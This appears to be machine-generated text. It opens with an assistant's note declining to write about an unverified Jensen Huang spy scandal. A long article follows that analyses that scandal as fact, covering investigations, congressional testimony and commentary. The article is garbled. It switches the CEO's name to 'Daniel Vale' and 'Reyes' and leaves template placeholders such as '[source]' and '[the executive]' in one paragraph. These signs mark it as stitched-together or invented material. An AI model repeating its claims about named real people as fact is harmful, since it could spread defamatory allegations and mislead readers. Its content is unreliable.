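I don't know of any evidence that Jensen Huang had a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, or of any investigations into one, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. The events may be more recent than my information. If you share your sources, I can write the paragraph from them. If the scandal is fictional, I can write it with an invented company and executive.

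| Run by | Concerns | Powers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's independent directors | Reported foreign targeting of Huang | Nvidia's staff, files and devices | Open, no report published |
| Megaspeed's outside lawyers | Megaspeed | Whatever Megaspeed lets them see | Announced in November, no findings published |
| Commerce Department | Megaspeed's exports | Subpoenas in the US, fines, the Entity List | Megaspeed blacklisted on 23 November |
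| Justice Department, export case | Megaspeed and other companies | Grand jury subpoenas, searches, charges | Nvidia subpoenaed; no public charges as of 1 December |
| Justice Department and FBI, foreign agent case | Alice Huang | The same | Reported on 6 December; no charges |
| Singapore's authorities | False declarations about servers | Searches, arrests and passports, within Singapore | Alice Huang warned in February 2026 |
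| House Foreign Affairs and China committees | Nvidia, Huang and the Commerce Department | Subpoenas | Transcripts released on 4 and 7 December |
| Senate Banking Committee | Nvidia and export enforcement | Subpoenas | Huang heard on 3 December, Lutnick due on 17 December |

### The companies' own inquiries

Joon Kim, the lawyer hired by Nvidia's directors, can question any employee and inspect the company's devices, because Nvidia can dismiss staff who refuse. He has no power over Alice Huang or Megaspeed, and the directors will decide how much of his work to publish. The closest thing to a finding so far is Nvidia's disclosure on 4 December that senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required. The disclosure does not establish whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang, which was the board's original question.

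Kim will also have to examine how Tim Teter, the general counsel, handled Megaspeed. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that, while considering Huang's return, the directors asked Teter whether he would stay. They evidently wanted to keep him, which is understandable in a crisis but somewhat awkward because the inquiry covers his own decisions.

Megaspeed's inquiry deserves less weight because the lawyers work for the main suspect and Alice Huang left the company more than a year before they started. An announcement that they had found nothing wrong would, by itself, be very weak evidence. A list of each server's serial number and current location would be much more useful, because US officials could check it against the sellers' records.

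### The export case and Singapore

The Commerce Department has so far found only a "significant risk" of diversion, which was enough for the Entity List but would not be enough for a conviction. The Justice Department's criminal case covers Megaspeed and other companies. Prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia in early December for help with the case, and EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) describes Nvidia as a witness in the smuggling cases.

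Federal prosecutors distinguish between a target, whom substantial evidence links to a crime; a subject, whose conduct falls within the investigation; and a witness, who merely has information. A witness is in a better position than a target or a subject, but prosecutors can change someone's status as they read the documents.

Singapore's police have the strongest powers over anything that happened in Singapore, and they have already used them in Alice Huang's case, which they ended in February 2026 with a stern warning. Authorities there may give such a warning instead of prosecuting. Singapore's High Court held in 2015 that a stern warning is only the authorities' opinion that someone committed an offence and does not establish guilt, so Singapore has neither convicted nor cleared her.

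### Alice Huang and the foreign agent laws

On 6 December CBS News reported that the Justice Department was looking into possible foreign agent violations in an inquiry concerning Alice Huang. AsiaOne's *FBI investigating Alice Huang for foreign agent violations* (2026) makes clear that this inquiry is separate from the export case. Tangermann's headline, *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia*, misdescribes both cases, because Nvidia is not the focus of either.

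According to Inquisitr, the FBI is considering two laws. The first is the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress passed in 1938 in response to Nazi propaganda. It applies to people who do political work, public relations or lobbying in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or person. They must register with the Justice Department and disclose whom they work for and what they are paid. The work itself is legal, and many Washington law firms are registered. Deliberately failing to register is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

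The second law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code, covers people who agree to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. The acts don't have to be political. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Justice Department officials have nicknamed the law "espionage lite" because they often use it against people with links to an intelligence service.

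Espionage laws concern information that is taken or passed on. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who gather or share national defence information to harm the United States or help another country, with life imprisonment or death in the worst cases. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The two foreign agent laws do not require prosecutors to show that the agent obtained any secret.

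Two men whom Tatlow discusses in Newsweek show the difference. A jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, the student in Chicago, under Section 951, although anybody could buy the background reports he sent to China. His handler, Xu Yanjun, sought aircraft engine technology, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage. If prosecutors charged Alice Huang as Ji was charged, and won, they would have shown that she worked for Beijing, but not that she learned anything from Jensen Huang's laptop.

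Both foreign agent laws also require conduct in the United States, which could be a serious obstacle to prosecution. The publicly documented meetings between the two Huangs took place in Singapore, Taiwan and China. Prosecutors may know of visits to California, or they could argue that calls and messages to people there count. But a woman who reported to a Chinese officer in China about a man she met in Shanghai may have broken neither law, even if everything the newspapers' sources say about her is true.

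If she is in China, she is unlikely to face trial even if she is indicted. An indictment would still be useful to the public, because prosecutors would have to set out specific acts and dates. So far, only unnamed officials have described the evidence.

### What Blanche cleared

Attorney General Todd Blanche gave television interviews on the day CBS published its report. AsiaOne summarises him as saying that the Justice Department had so far found no evidence that Nvidia or Jensen Huang had committed crimes. Inquisitr summarises him as saying that prosecutors had no evidence to charge Huang or anyone at Nvidia. The second claim is slightly weaker, since prosecutors can have some evidence against a person but not enough to charge him.

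On either version, Blanche cleared Nvidia and Jensen Huang of crimes, based on the evidence available by 6 December. He did not clear Alice Huang or Megaspeed, or rule out civil violations. Civil violations are often easier to prove because the Commerce Department can fine a seller without showing that it meant to break the rules. Whether Jensen Huang should have reported the relationship under his security clearance is also mostly an administrative question.

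The timing also limits what Blanche could know. Prosecutors had served the subpoenas only days earlier, and a company of Nvidia's size usually needs weeks to produce this kind of material. Blanche had also assured Nvidia's directors in November that the government had no evidence against Huang, so announcing any would have embarrassed him. His statement is fairly good evidence that prosecutors were not about to charge Huang, but rather weak evidence about what they will find in Nvidia's files.

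### Three days of questions in Congress

Huang answered questions for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Teter for about nine hours the next day. Both gave sworn evidence behind closed doors to the chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Huang said "I do not recall" or "I don't know" about once every two and a half minutes.

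For several days, the public knew only what lawmakers chose to tell reporters. The committees released Huang's transcript on 4 December and Teter's redacted, 183-page transcript on 7 December.

Teter's interview produced more new information, much of it about the H200, the older Nvidia chip that President Trump agreed to let China buy. Teter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had asked for his help with the draft security conditions, and that the Chinese buyers he consulted included ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Evans. Nvidia then shipped a fairly small number of H200s before shipments stopped. It had delivered none by the end of May 2026, so these shipments must have come later. Teter knew of no checks that Nvidia made inside China on where those chips ended up.

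Trump had announced in 2025 that the government would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from selling the H20, a weaker chip, in China. Teter also said, contrary to the usual account of the deal, that Nvidia had refused to pay without a legal basis and had paid nothing on the few chips it shipped, according to Gooding in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*.

Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If it could already do so in July 2025, it could have seen Megaspeed's order for 249 racks through the server maker Aivres. Teter also said he did not know whether even fifty missing Blackwell chips would have raised an alarm at Nvidia. A single rack holds 72 chips, so a small theft could apparently have gone unnoticed.

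Teter said he understood that the White House had sent his lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, which lets a president keep certain communications within the government confidential. Asked what authority the White House had to instruct him, he replied, "I'm not aware of any. I haven't read the letter." He said the instruction had not limited his answers. Gooding notes that the scope of the White House's concern remains unclear.

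Huang's public appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December was shorter and more theatrical, and each senator had only a few minutes. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about diversion, and he answered, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). One of his answers at the hearing does help in comparing his testimony with Teter's.

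### Where Huang and Teter disagree

On 2 December, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, while Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). After the transcripts were released, Combs (2026) reported several disagreements in *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals*. Only one of the main disagreements is a plain contradiction.

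Huang and Teter gave different accounts of when Huang learned of Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang said he learned "quite a bit later," while Teter said Huang knew "right away." Inquisitr reports that Huang added, "Nobody asked me," whereas Teter testified, "I told him that we should do it." Although Huang often said that he did not recall, he gave a definite answer here, and it contradicts Teter's if both men meant the same event.

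Huang and Teter may both have told the truth. The Commerce and Justice departments date the block to June 2025, while Teter dates it to October. But Teter also said, "I'm not sure whether there was any other block before then," according to Dominican Republic Post's *US lawmakers release transcript of talk with Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter* (2026), which carries an Al Jazeera report. Nvidia's compliance staff could have stopped sales in June without telling either man, and Teter could have ordered a second block in October and informed Huang at once. Huang would then have learned of the first block months late.

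Huang's Senate testimony makes this less likely. Senator Mike Rounds asked him why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Mollman reports that Huang said inspections had raised concerns because Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes". This closely resembles the episode that Teter places in October, when Nvidia's team could not open crates at a Malaysian site. Huang seems to have been referring to that episode, whatever its date.

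He also gave the senators a reason for the block that he had not recalled knowing two days earlier. Nvidia's lawyers may have reminded him in between, which would be proper. But if his memory was that poor on 1 December, his definite claim to have learned of the block late is not very reliable either.

Teter's version is more credible than Huang's. He was contradicting a man who is still his boss, and a general counsel would normally tell the chief executive about dropping a customer that had bought billions of dollars of hardware. Teter does have a personal interest, because if nobody told Huang, the failure was largely Teter's. Huang says Megaspeed was only a small customer by then, which would make it easier to believe that nobody told him about it. The dated entries in the no-sell list, and any messages between the two men about it, should settle most of the dispute.

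Even a clear contradiction would not prove perjury. A prosecutor would have to show that Huang knew his answer was false, and under the general perjury law, one witness's uncorroborated testimony would not be enough.

The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for export compliance. Huang said Teter had "ultimate control" of it. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort", though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he ran. They agree on the reporting line, so their dispute is mainly about blame. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, recalled Teter mentioning a group of about 52 people, and concluded that "there was no one really in charge". That seems a fair worry, and it matters more than which man described the arrangement better.

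Meeks also found it "incredible" that Huang had not mentioned Alice Huang's request for a job, which Teter disclosed. The record suggests that Huang left it out, but he was not denying it, since two days after his House interview he told the senators that she had been interested in working for Nvidia. His silence on 1 December would be more serious if someone had asked him directly what he and Alice Huang discussed when they last met.

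Huang sounded more reassuring than Teter about whether Megaspeed had diverted chips, although neither man claimed to know where all the chips were. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Teter said he did not know of any diversion "even today", but that Nvidia had not physically checked every processor and could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date.

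Teter also compared Nvidia's chips to Dell laptops, which have no built-in tracker. The comparison fairly describes the older chips. It and Huang's testimony about Fleet Intelligence can both be true, because Fleet Intelligence is software that someone has to run on the machines.

The gaps in Jensen Huang's memory matter most where the committee has no second witness. He said he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details, and Teter could fill in some of them. No one has given a comparable account of what he said to Alice Huang.

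### What comes next

Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, said on 3 December that the committee would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents and correspondence. Such a demand would make it much harder to claim later that a deletion was innocent, though it would not require Nvidia to hand over any records. The demand matters particularly for Huang, who testified that he routinely deletes his messages. Destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime.

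If Congress subpoenas Nvidia's directors, as Senator Pete Ricketts wants, they will probably refuse to discuss legal advice, although congressional committees have long maintained that attorney–client privilege does not bind them. Congress could vote to hold a director who defied a subpoena in contempt, but it would normally have to refer the case for prosecution to the Justice Department, whose head gave the directors the assurance that senators want to ask about.

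House committee subpoenas lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Democrats then take control of both chambers. Mast and his fellow chairman, John Moolenaar, have called for further investigation but have only a few weeks left to lead it. Democrats have begun their own inquiries. On 7 December Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Huang for more records on Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom, according to Inquisitr.

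Before then, Mast has questions for the Commerce Department's Kessler. Stephen Wilcox, a former official of the export control bureau, says that subpoenas for Kessler and other senior staff could help show who took part in the decision not to blacklist Megaspeed earlier. On 19 November Meeks and another House Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the evidence or the targets in the Megaspeed case, and whether he had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia himself. Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, reports the letter and a Commerce official's statement that Kessler had not explicitly authorised Nvidia to contact his investigators beforehand.

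Lutnick is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn, transcribed interview behind closed doors on 17 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). Scott had invited him to a public hearing on 10 December, but Lutnick pulled out and agreed to testify only after Scott threatened to compel him.

The senators will probably focus on the 17 months between the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 and its blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the Treasury, State and Defense departments urged Commerce for months to act. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce. House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick once ran and his sons now lead, affected his decisions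 on chip exports.

Trump has backed Lutnick, and a White House official said on 7 December that the president had complete confidence in him. When the Banking Committee announced the interview, it did not say whether it would publish the transcript.

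## Espionage, corruption or weak enforcement: how the scandal has been read

Commentators mostly agree on the basic facts of the scandal but disagree about which matter most. Reed ranked them by how "sketchy" they are. In her ranking, it is bad for a chief executive to sleep with a major client, worse if the client may be breaking the law, worse still if the client may be spying for America's main rival, and worst if the US government knew and did almost nothing. People most concerned about the spying tend to want the chief executive, Daniel Vale, gone, while those most concerned about the government's inaction focus on the White House and the Commerce Department.

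### The spy story

Potter (2026), in *Goodbye, Mr. Chips*, calls this the worst national security scandal in American history and compares it with the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. The comparison weakens her argument because, as she notes, the evidence against the Rosenbergs included a sketch of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and nobody has produced anything like that here. Her complaint is also largely about chips reaching China, which would be just as harmful if Alice Huang had never met a spy.

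Mowshowitz made a more careful case on 10 November, when he wrote that Huang "must resign". He would be "very surprised" if Huang had known that a Chinese agent was compromising him, but he thinks Huang should have suspected it. He also says that Alice Huang did not have to be a spy for the chip sales to endanger national security. His demand for a resignation therefore does not depend on the spying allegation. Huang had hidden an affair with a customer who was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, and that alone was a serious failure of judgement.

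In *The Honey Trap and the Hard Drive*, Paul doubts the spy story because the supposed operation looks "ham-handed". Alice Huang appeared in public photographs beside the man she was supposedly targeting, and Beijing was already steering Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, so it is unclear what it wanted from Nvidia. I don't find either point very strong. The first is weaker, because a customer's executive has good reason to stand next to a supplier at a trade fair, and hiding would have looked odder. Paul still concludes that Beijing could have gained something, since gathering information takes little effort and the scandal has damaged trust among Americans whether or not anyone planned it.

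US officials have told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the affair, according to [source], which is the more serious problem for the spy story. This undercuts the claim that the ministry sent [the woman] to seduce [the executive], but she could still have reported on him later. A confidential [company] document in the ministry's files, traceable to her, would make the spy story much stronger. A reliable record of her talks with the ministry's officer, showing that she told him nothing about [the company] or [the executive], would more or less refute it.

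### Money and political protection

The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list carried The Economist's article on the scandal under the headline *Ljubavnica nije jedini problem najvažnije kompanije na svijetu* (2026) ("The mistress is not the only problem of the most important company in the world"). According to the subheading, Huang's transgressions might soon prove even more serious.

Several American writers see corruption as the larger problem. Schwartz quotes Kelsey Atherton of the Center for International Policy, a think tank, who calls the spy-thriller framing "misleading", and Jonah Goldberg of The Dispatch, a conservative, who says the "more important scandal here is not the sex". Wright, also a conservative, calls the reinstatement a demonstration of the White House's "raw political power" in *Trump's Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks* (2026) and warns that congressional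 investigations could hurt both Trump and Vance. On the left, the Center for American Progress argues in *Trump's Strong-Arming To Return Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO Demonstrates a Rigged* (2026) that real accountability will now have to come from Congress, the states, shareholders and future administrations.

In *Nvidia Case Is a Test for Congress*, Michael Waldman (2026), who runs the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, bases his case on an exchange with CNBC. A reporter asked Trump whether he had assured Nvidia's board that Huang would not be prosecuted, and he replied, "I gave them enough assurance." Waldman suggests that Trump may have told prosecutors to look away or promised pardons, though he acknowledges that this is speculation by writing "maybe" twice. Trump could have meant the assurance on national security, which Nvidia disclosed. But it is alarming that a president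 who was asked directly about prosecution did not say no.

Waldman also claims, citing a New York Times report, that US spy agencies are certain Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence. His main argument doesn't depend on the agencies being right, because a president who shields an ally from investigation does wrong even if the ally is innocent.

Trump also had money at stake. *Trump's Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Trump, who owns Nvidia shares, made up to $15 million after Huang's return. The shares rose by about a third, which would imply he held up to $45 million in Nvidia stock beforehand. Donald Trump Jr. represents an investment firm with a large stake in Nvidia, and Eric Trump has invested alongside a data centre company that benefited from the rally.

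This is a clear conflict of interest, but it does not show why Trump acted, because any president would have worried about a collapse in the shares of the country's most important company. The conflict may also be legal. The main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that prosecutors cannot charge a president over his official dealings with the Justice Department.

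Trump's defence is that the government looked into Huang first. He told CNBC that it "did a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was "exonerated". *Executive Branch-Nvidians* (Kuo, 2026) reports that Huang, asked about this under oath, said he was "not personally aware of the study". Investigators don't have to tell a person they are looking into him, so Huang's answer does not prove that Trump invented the study. But only Huang could tell them what he had said to Alice Huang in private, and it is hard to see how they could have exonerated him without asking him.

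The charge of political protection would be much weaker if career officials had finished a proper assessment before Trump called the board, and it had cleared Huang. If a message tied the assurance, or an export licence, to Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom, the suspicious pattern would amount to something close to bribery.

Congress may struggle to get such records. According to Waldman, an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says that private citizens who have advised the president can claim executive privilege. No court has endorsed this view, and Waldman expects judges to reject it, but litigation takes time. Huang has advised Trump often enough that the administration could try to apply the argument to him.

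Mowshowitz had moved towards the corruption reading within a week. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026), he argues that the most important scandal, Nvidia's years of lobbying to weaken the export controls, was public long before the affair. He calls this "corruption" and alludes to a "less nice term", presumably treason. The Constitution limits treason to waging war on the United States or aiding its enemies, and lobbying for sales to a country with which it is at peace falls far short of that. He also writes that Jensen Huang "knew" Alice Huang was central to diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. Jensen Huang denies having believed that Megaspeed diverted any, and no public evidence shows that he did believe it.

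### Dependence on one company

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, whom Heer quotes, thinks Washington and Silicon Valley have protected Huang because it "keeps the system moving and the money flowing". He finds it ironic that many of the people who say America must build AI at all costs because China is so dangerous also overlook an affair with a woman suspected of working for China.

Michelle Goldberg explains this dependence in a New York Times column, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *When you're a star they let you compromise national security* (2026). Nvidia guarantees hundreds of billions of dollars in loans to companies that build data centres. The guarantees help these companies borrow money for data centres full of Nvidia chips. If lenders lost faith in Nvidia, its guarantees would be worth less, builders would find it harder to borrow, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips. The Times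 estimates that Nvidia would be the country's tenth-largest bank if it were one. Goldberg concludes that Huang made it "extremely expensive for anyone to hold him accountable".

This is a good explanation of why so many people with no interest in export policy wanted him back. In *This Is the Problem With Oligarchy Right Here*, Cooper (2026) concludes more broadly that no company should be so central that its chief executive's love life can threaten the economy. In *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, Dayen (2026) complained before the Senate hearing that the House had not focused on Nvidia's business model. He has a point, because replacing Huang would leave the loan guarantees in place.

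But the system could depend on Nvidia without depending on Huang personally. His absence in November is only a limited test of this, because he returned after eleven days. If lenders raised rates or held back loans to data centre builders in that time, that would support the idea that the system needs him. If their terms barely changed, the people who rescued him were protecting a share price or a friend, and the fear of a wider collapse was mistaken.

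### Failed enforcement

Olmsted (2026) reports in *Elizabeth Warren Warns Jensen Huang He May Have Broken 3 Sets of Laws* that Senator Warren cared less about the affair than about the chip sales and the government's failure to stop them, and that she warned Huang at the December hearing that he might have broken three sets of laws. Some Republicans share her concern about the government's role. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said it appeared that the Commerce Department had "allowed the Communist Party of China to circumvent our export controls".

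The weak-enforcement reading does not depend on whether there was a spy or an affair. In *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, called the company potentially one of the foremost threats to national security, a month before the New York Times first wrote about Megaspeed. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, described several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Rostoum (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, treats the spy scandal as a symptom of gaps in export controls.

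Megaspeed should have been easy to notice. Thompson reports that its assets grew from about $33 million at the end of 2023 to nearly $3 billion a year later. Mowshowitz, in *Jensen Huang Resigns After Having Another Affair In Addition to the Chinese Spy* (2026), relays the financial journalist Tracy Alloway's remark that Nvidia could easily have sold the same chips to Americans. Nvidia could therefore have turned Megaspeed away at little cost, which makes greed a poorer explanation for the sales but also makes them harder to excuse.

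Critics who blame weak enforcement disagree on the remedy. Filipovic (2026), in *The Jensen Huang Lesson*, argues that the affair is a reason not to trust AI companies to police themselves. Huang had said they had every incentive to follow the rules, and she replies that he had every incentive too. Aaronson (2026), in *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption*, blames the controls for fuelling corruption. As with other kinds of licensing, companies will spend a great deal to get an official's approval if it is worth billions. But that is at least as good an argument for taking the decision away from individual officials as for dropping the controls.

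The strongest evidence for the weak-enforcement reading would be a 2025 memo showing that Commerce investigators asked to blacklist Megaspeed and a superior refused. That reading would be much weaker if the Justice Department had asked Commerce to wait so that a listing would not alert suspects. The long delay would then have been deliberate, to help a prosecution, though Singapore's complaints about slow cooperation would still need explaining.

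### The case for Huang

The spying allegation is unproved, as Huang's defenders say. Heer, who is no admirer of Huang, writes that ordinary citizens find it especially hard to know when to trust intelligence agencies and careful leaks. Vice President Vance said that he had seen no evidence of a crime and that "We try people based on evidence." That is the right rule for a criminal court, but a board choosing a chief executive does not have to wait for a conviction. Huang has admitted much of what counts against him as an executive, including the concealment.

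They also say the affair was private. Hale (2026), in *A Private Matter*, describes their argument that many powerful men have survived affairs, that companies which pushed such men out have often done badly, and that losing his job was too harsh a punishment. Hale agrees with much of this but thinks it misses the point, because Reyes's trouble came from lying. I think Hale is mostly right. An affair with someone outside the business would have been between Reyes and his family, but this one involved a customer under federal investigation, and Reyes let his company call their dealings normal.

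The most practical defence is that removing Huang would hurt the country. Trump said after the reinstatement that he had done "a great thing for our country", and Nvidia's size makes the worry reasonable. But he also suggested on CNBC that Huang might become "angry at our country" if he did not get his job back. Michelle Goldberg notes that this fits badly with the assurance that Huang was no security risk. If Trump meant the remark seriously, it was a reason to replace Huang.

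In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang is getting his CEO job back*, Nalick replies that companies have historically done better when their boards acted on misconduct by top executives. That average is useful, but it does not show what was best for Nvidia. Boards that act on misconduct may simply be better boards, whose companies would have done well anyway, and probably few of those companies relied on one man as heavily as Nvidia does.

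### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

Albert Wu and Michelle Kuo, who write about Taiwan, say they are not normally inclined to defend a tech billionaire, but "incomplete and casually racist mainstream coverage" moved them to do so in *Oh, Jensen!* (2026). They point out that the FBI and the Justice Department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, and they object to the stock story of a foolish man in a honey trap.

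Earlier prosecutions support their view. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage, but it ended up charging many academics over undisclosed ties to China. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme in 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

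As officials describe it, the allegation against Alice Huang rests on surveillance and on contacts with an officer of a named ministry, not on her ancestry. Her job at Megaspeed was also a fair reason for caution. The coverage is much harder to defend where it drops the word "suspected". Filipovic calls her "a Chinese spy", and readers who see that often enough may start to wonder about the Chinese engineer in the next office, about whom no agency has alleged anything.

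Jensen Huang, who was born in Taiwan and came to the United States as a child, deserves some of the same care. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued for much the same chip sales, so anyone who takes Huang's lobbying as a sign of disloyalty would have to say the same of Sacks.
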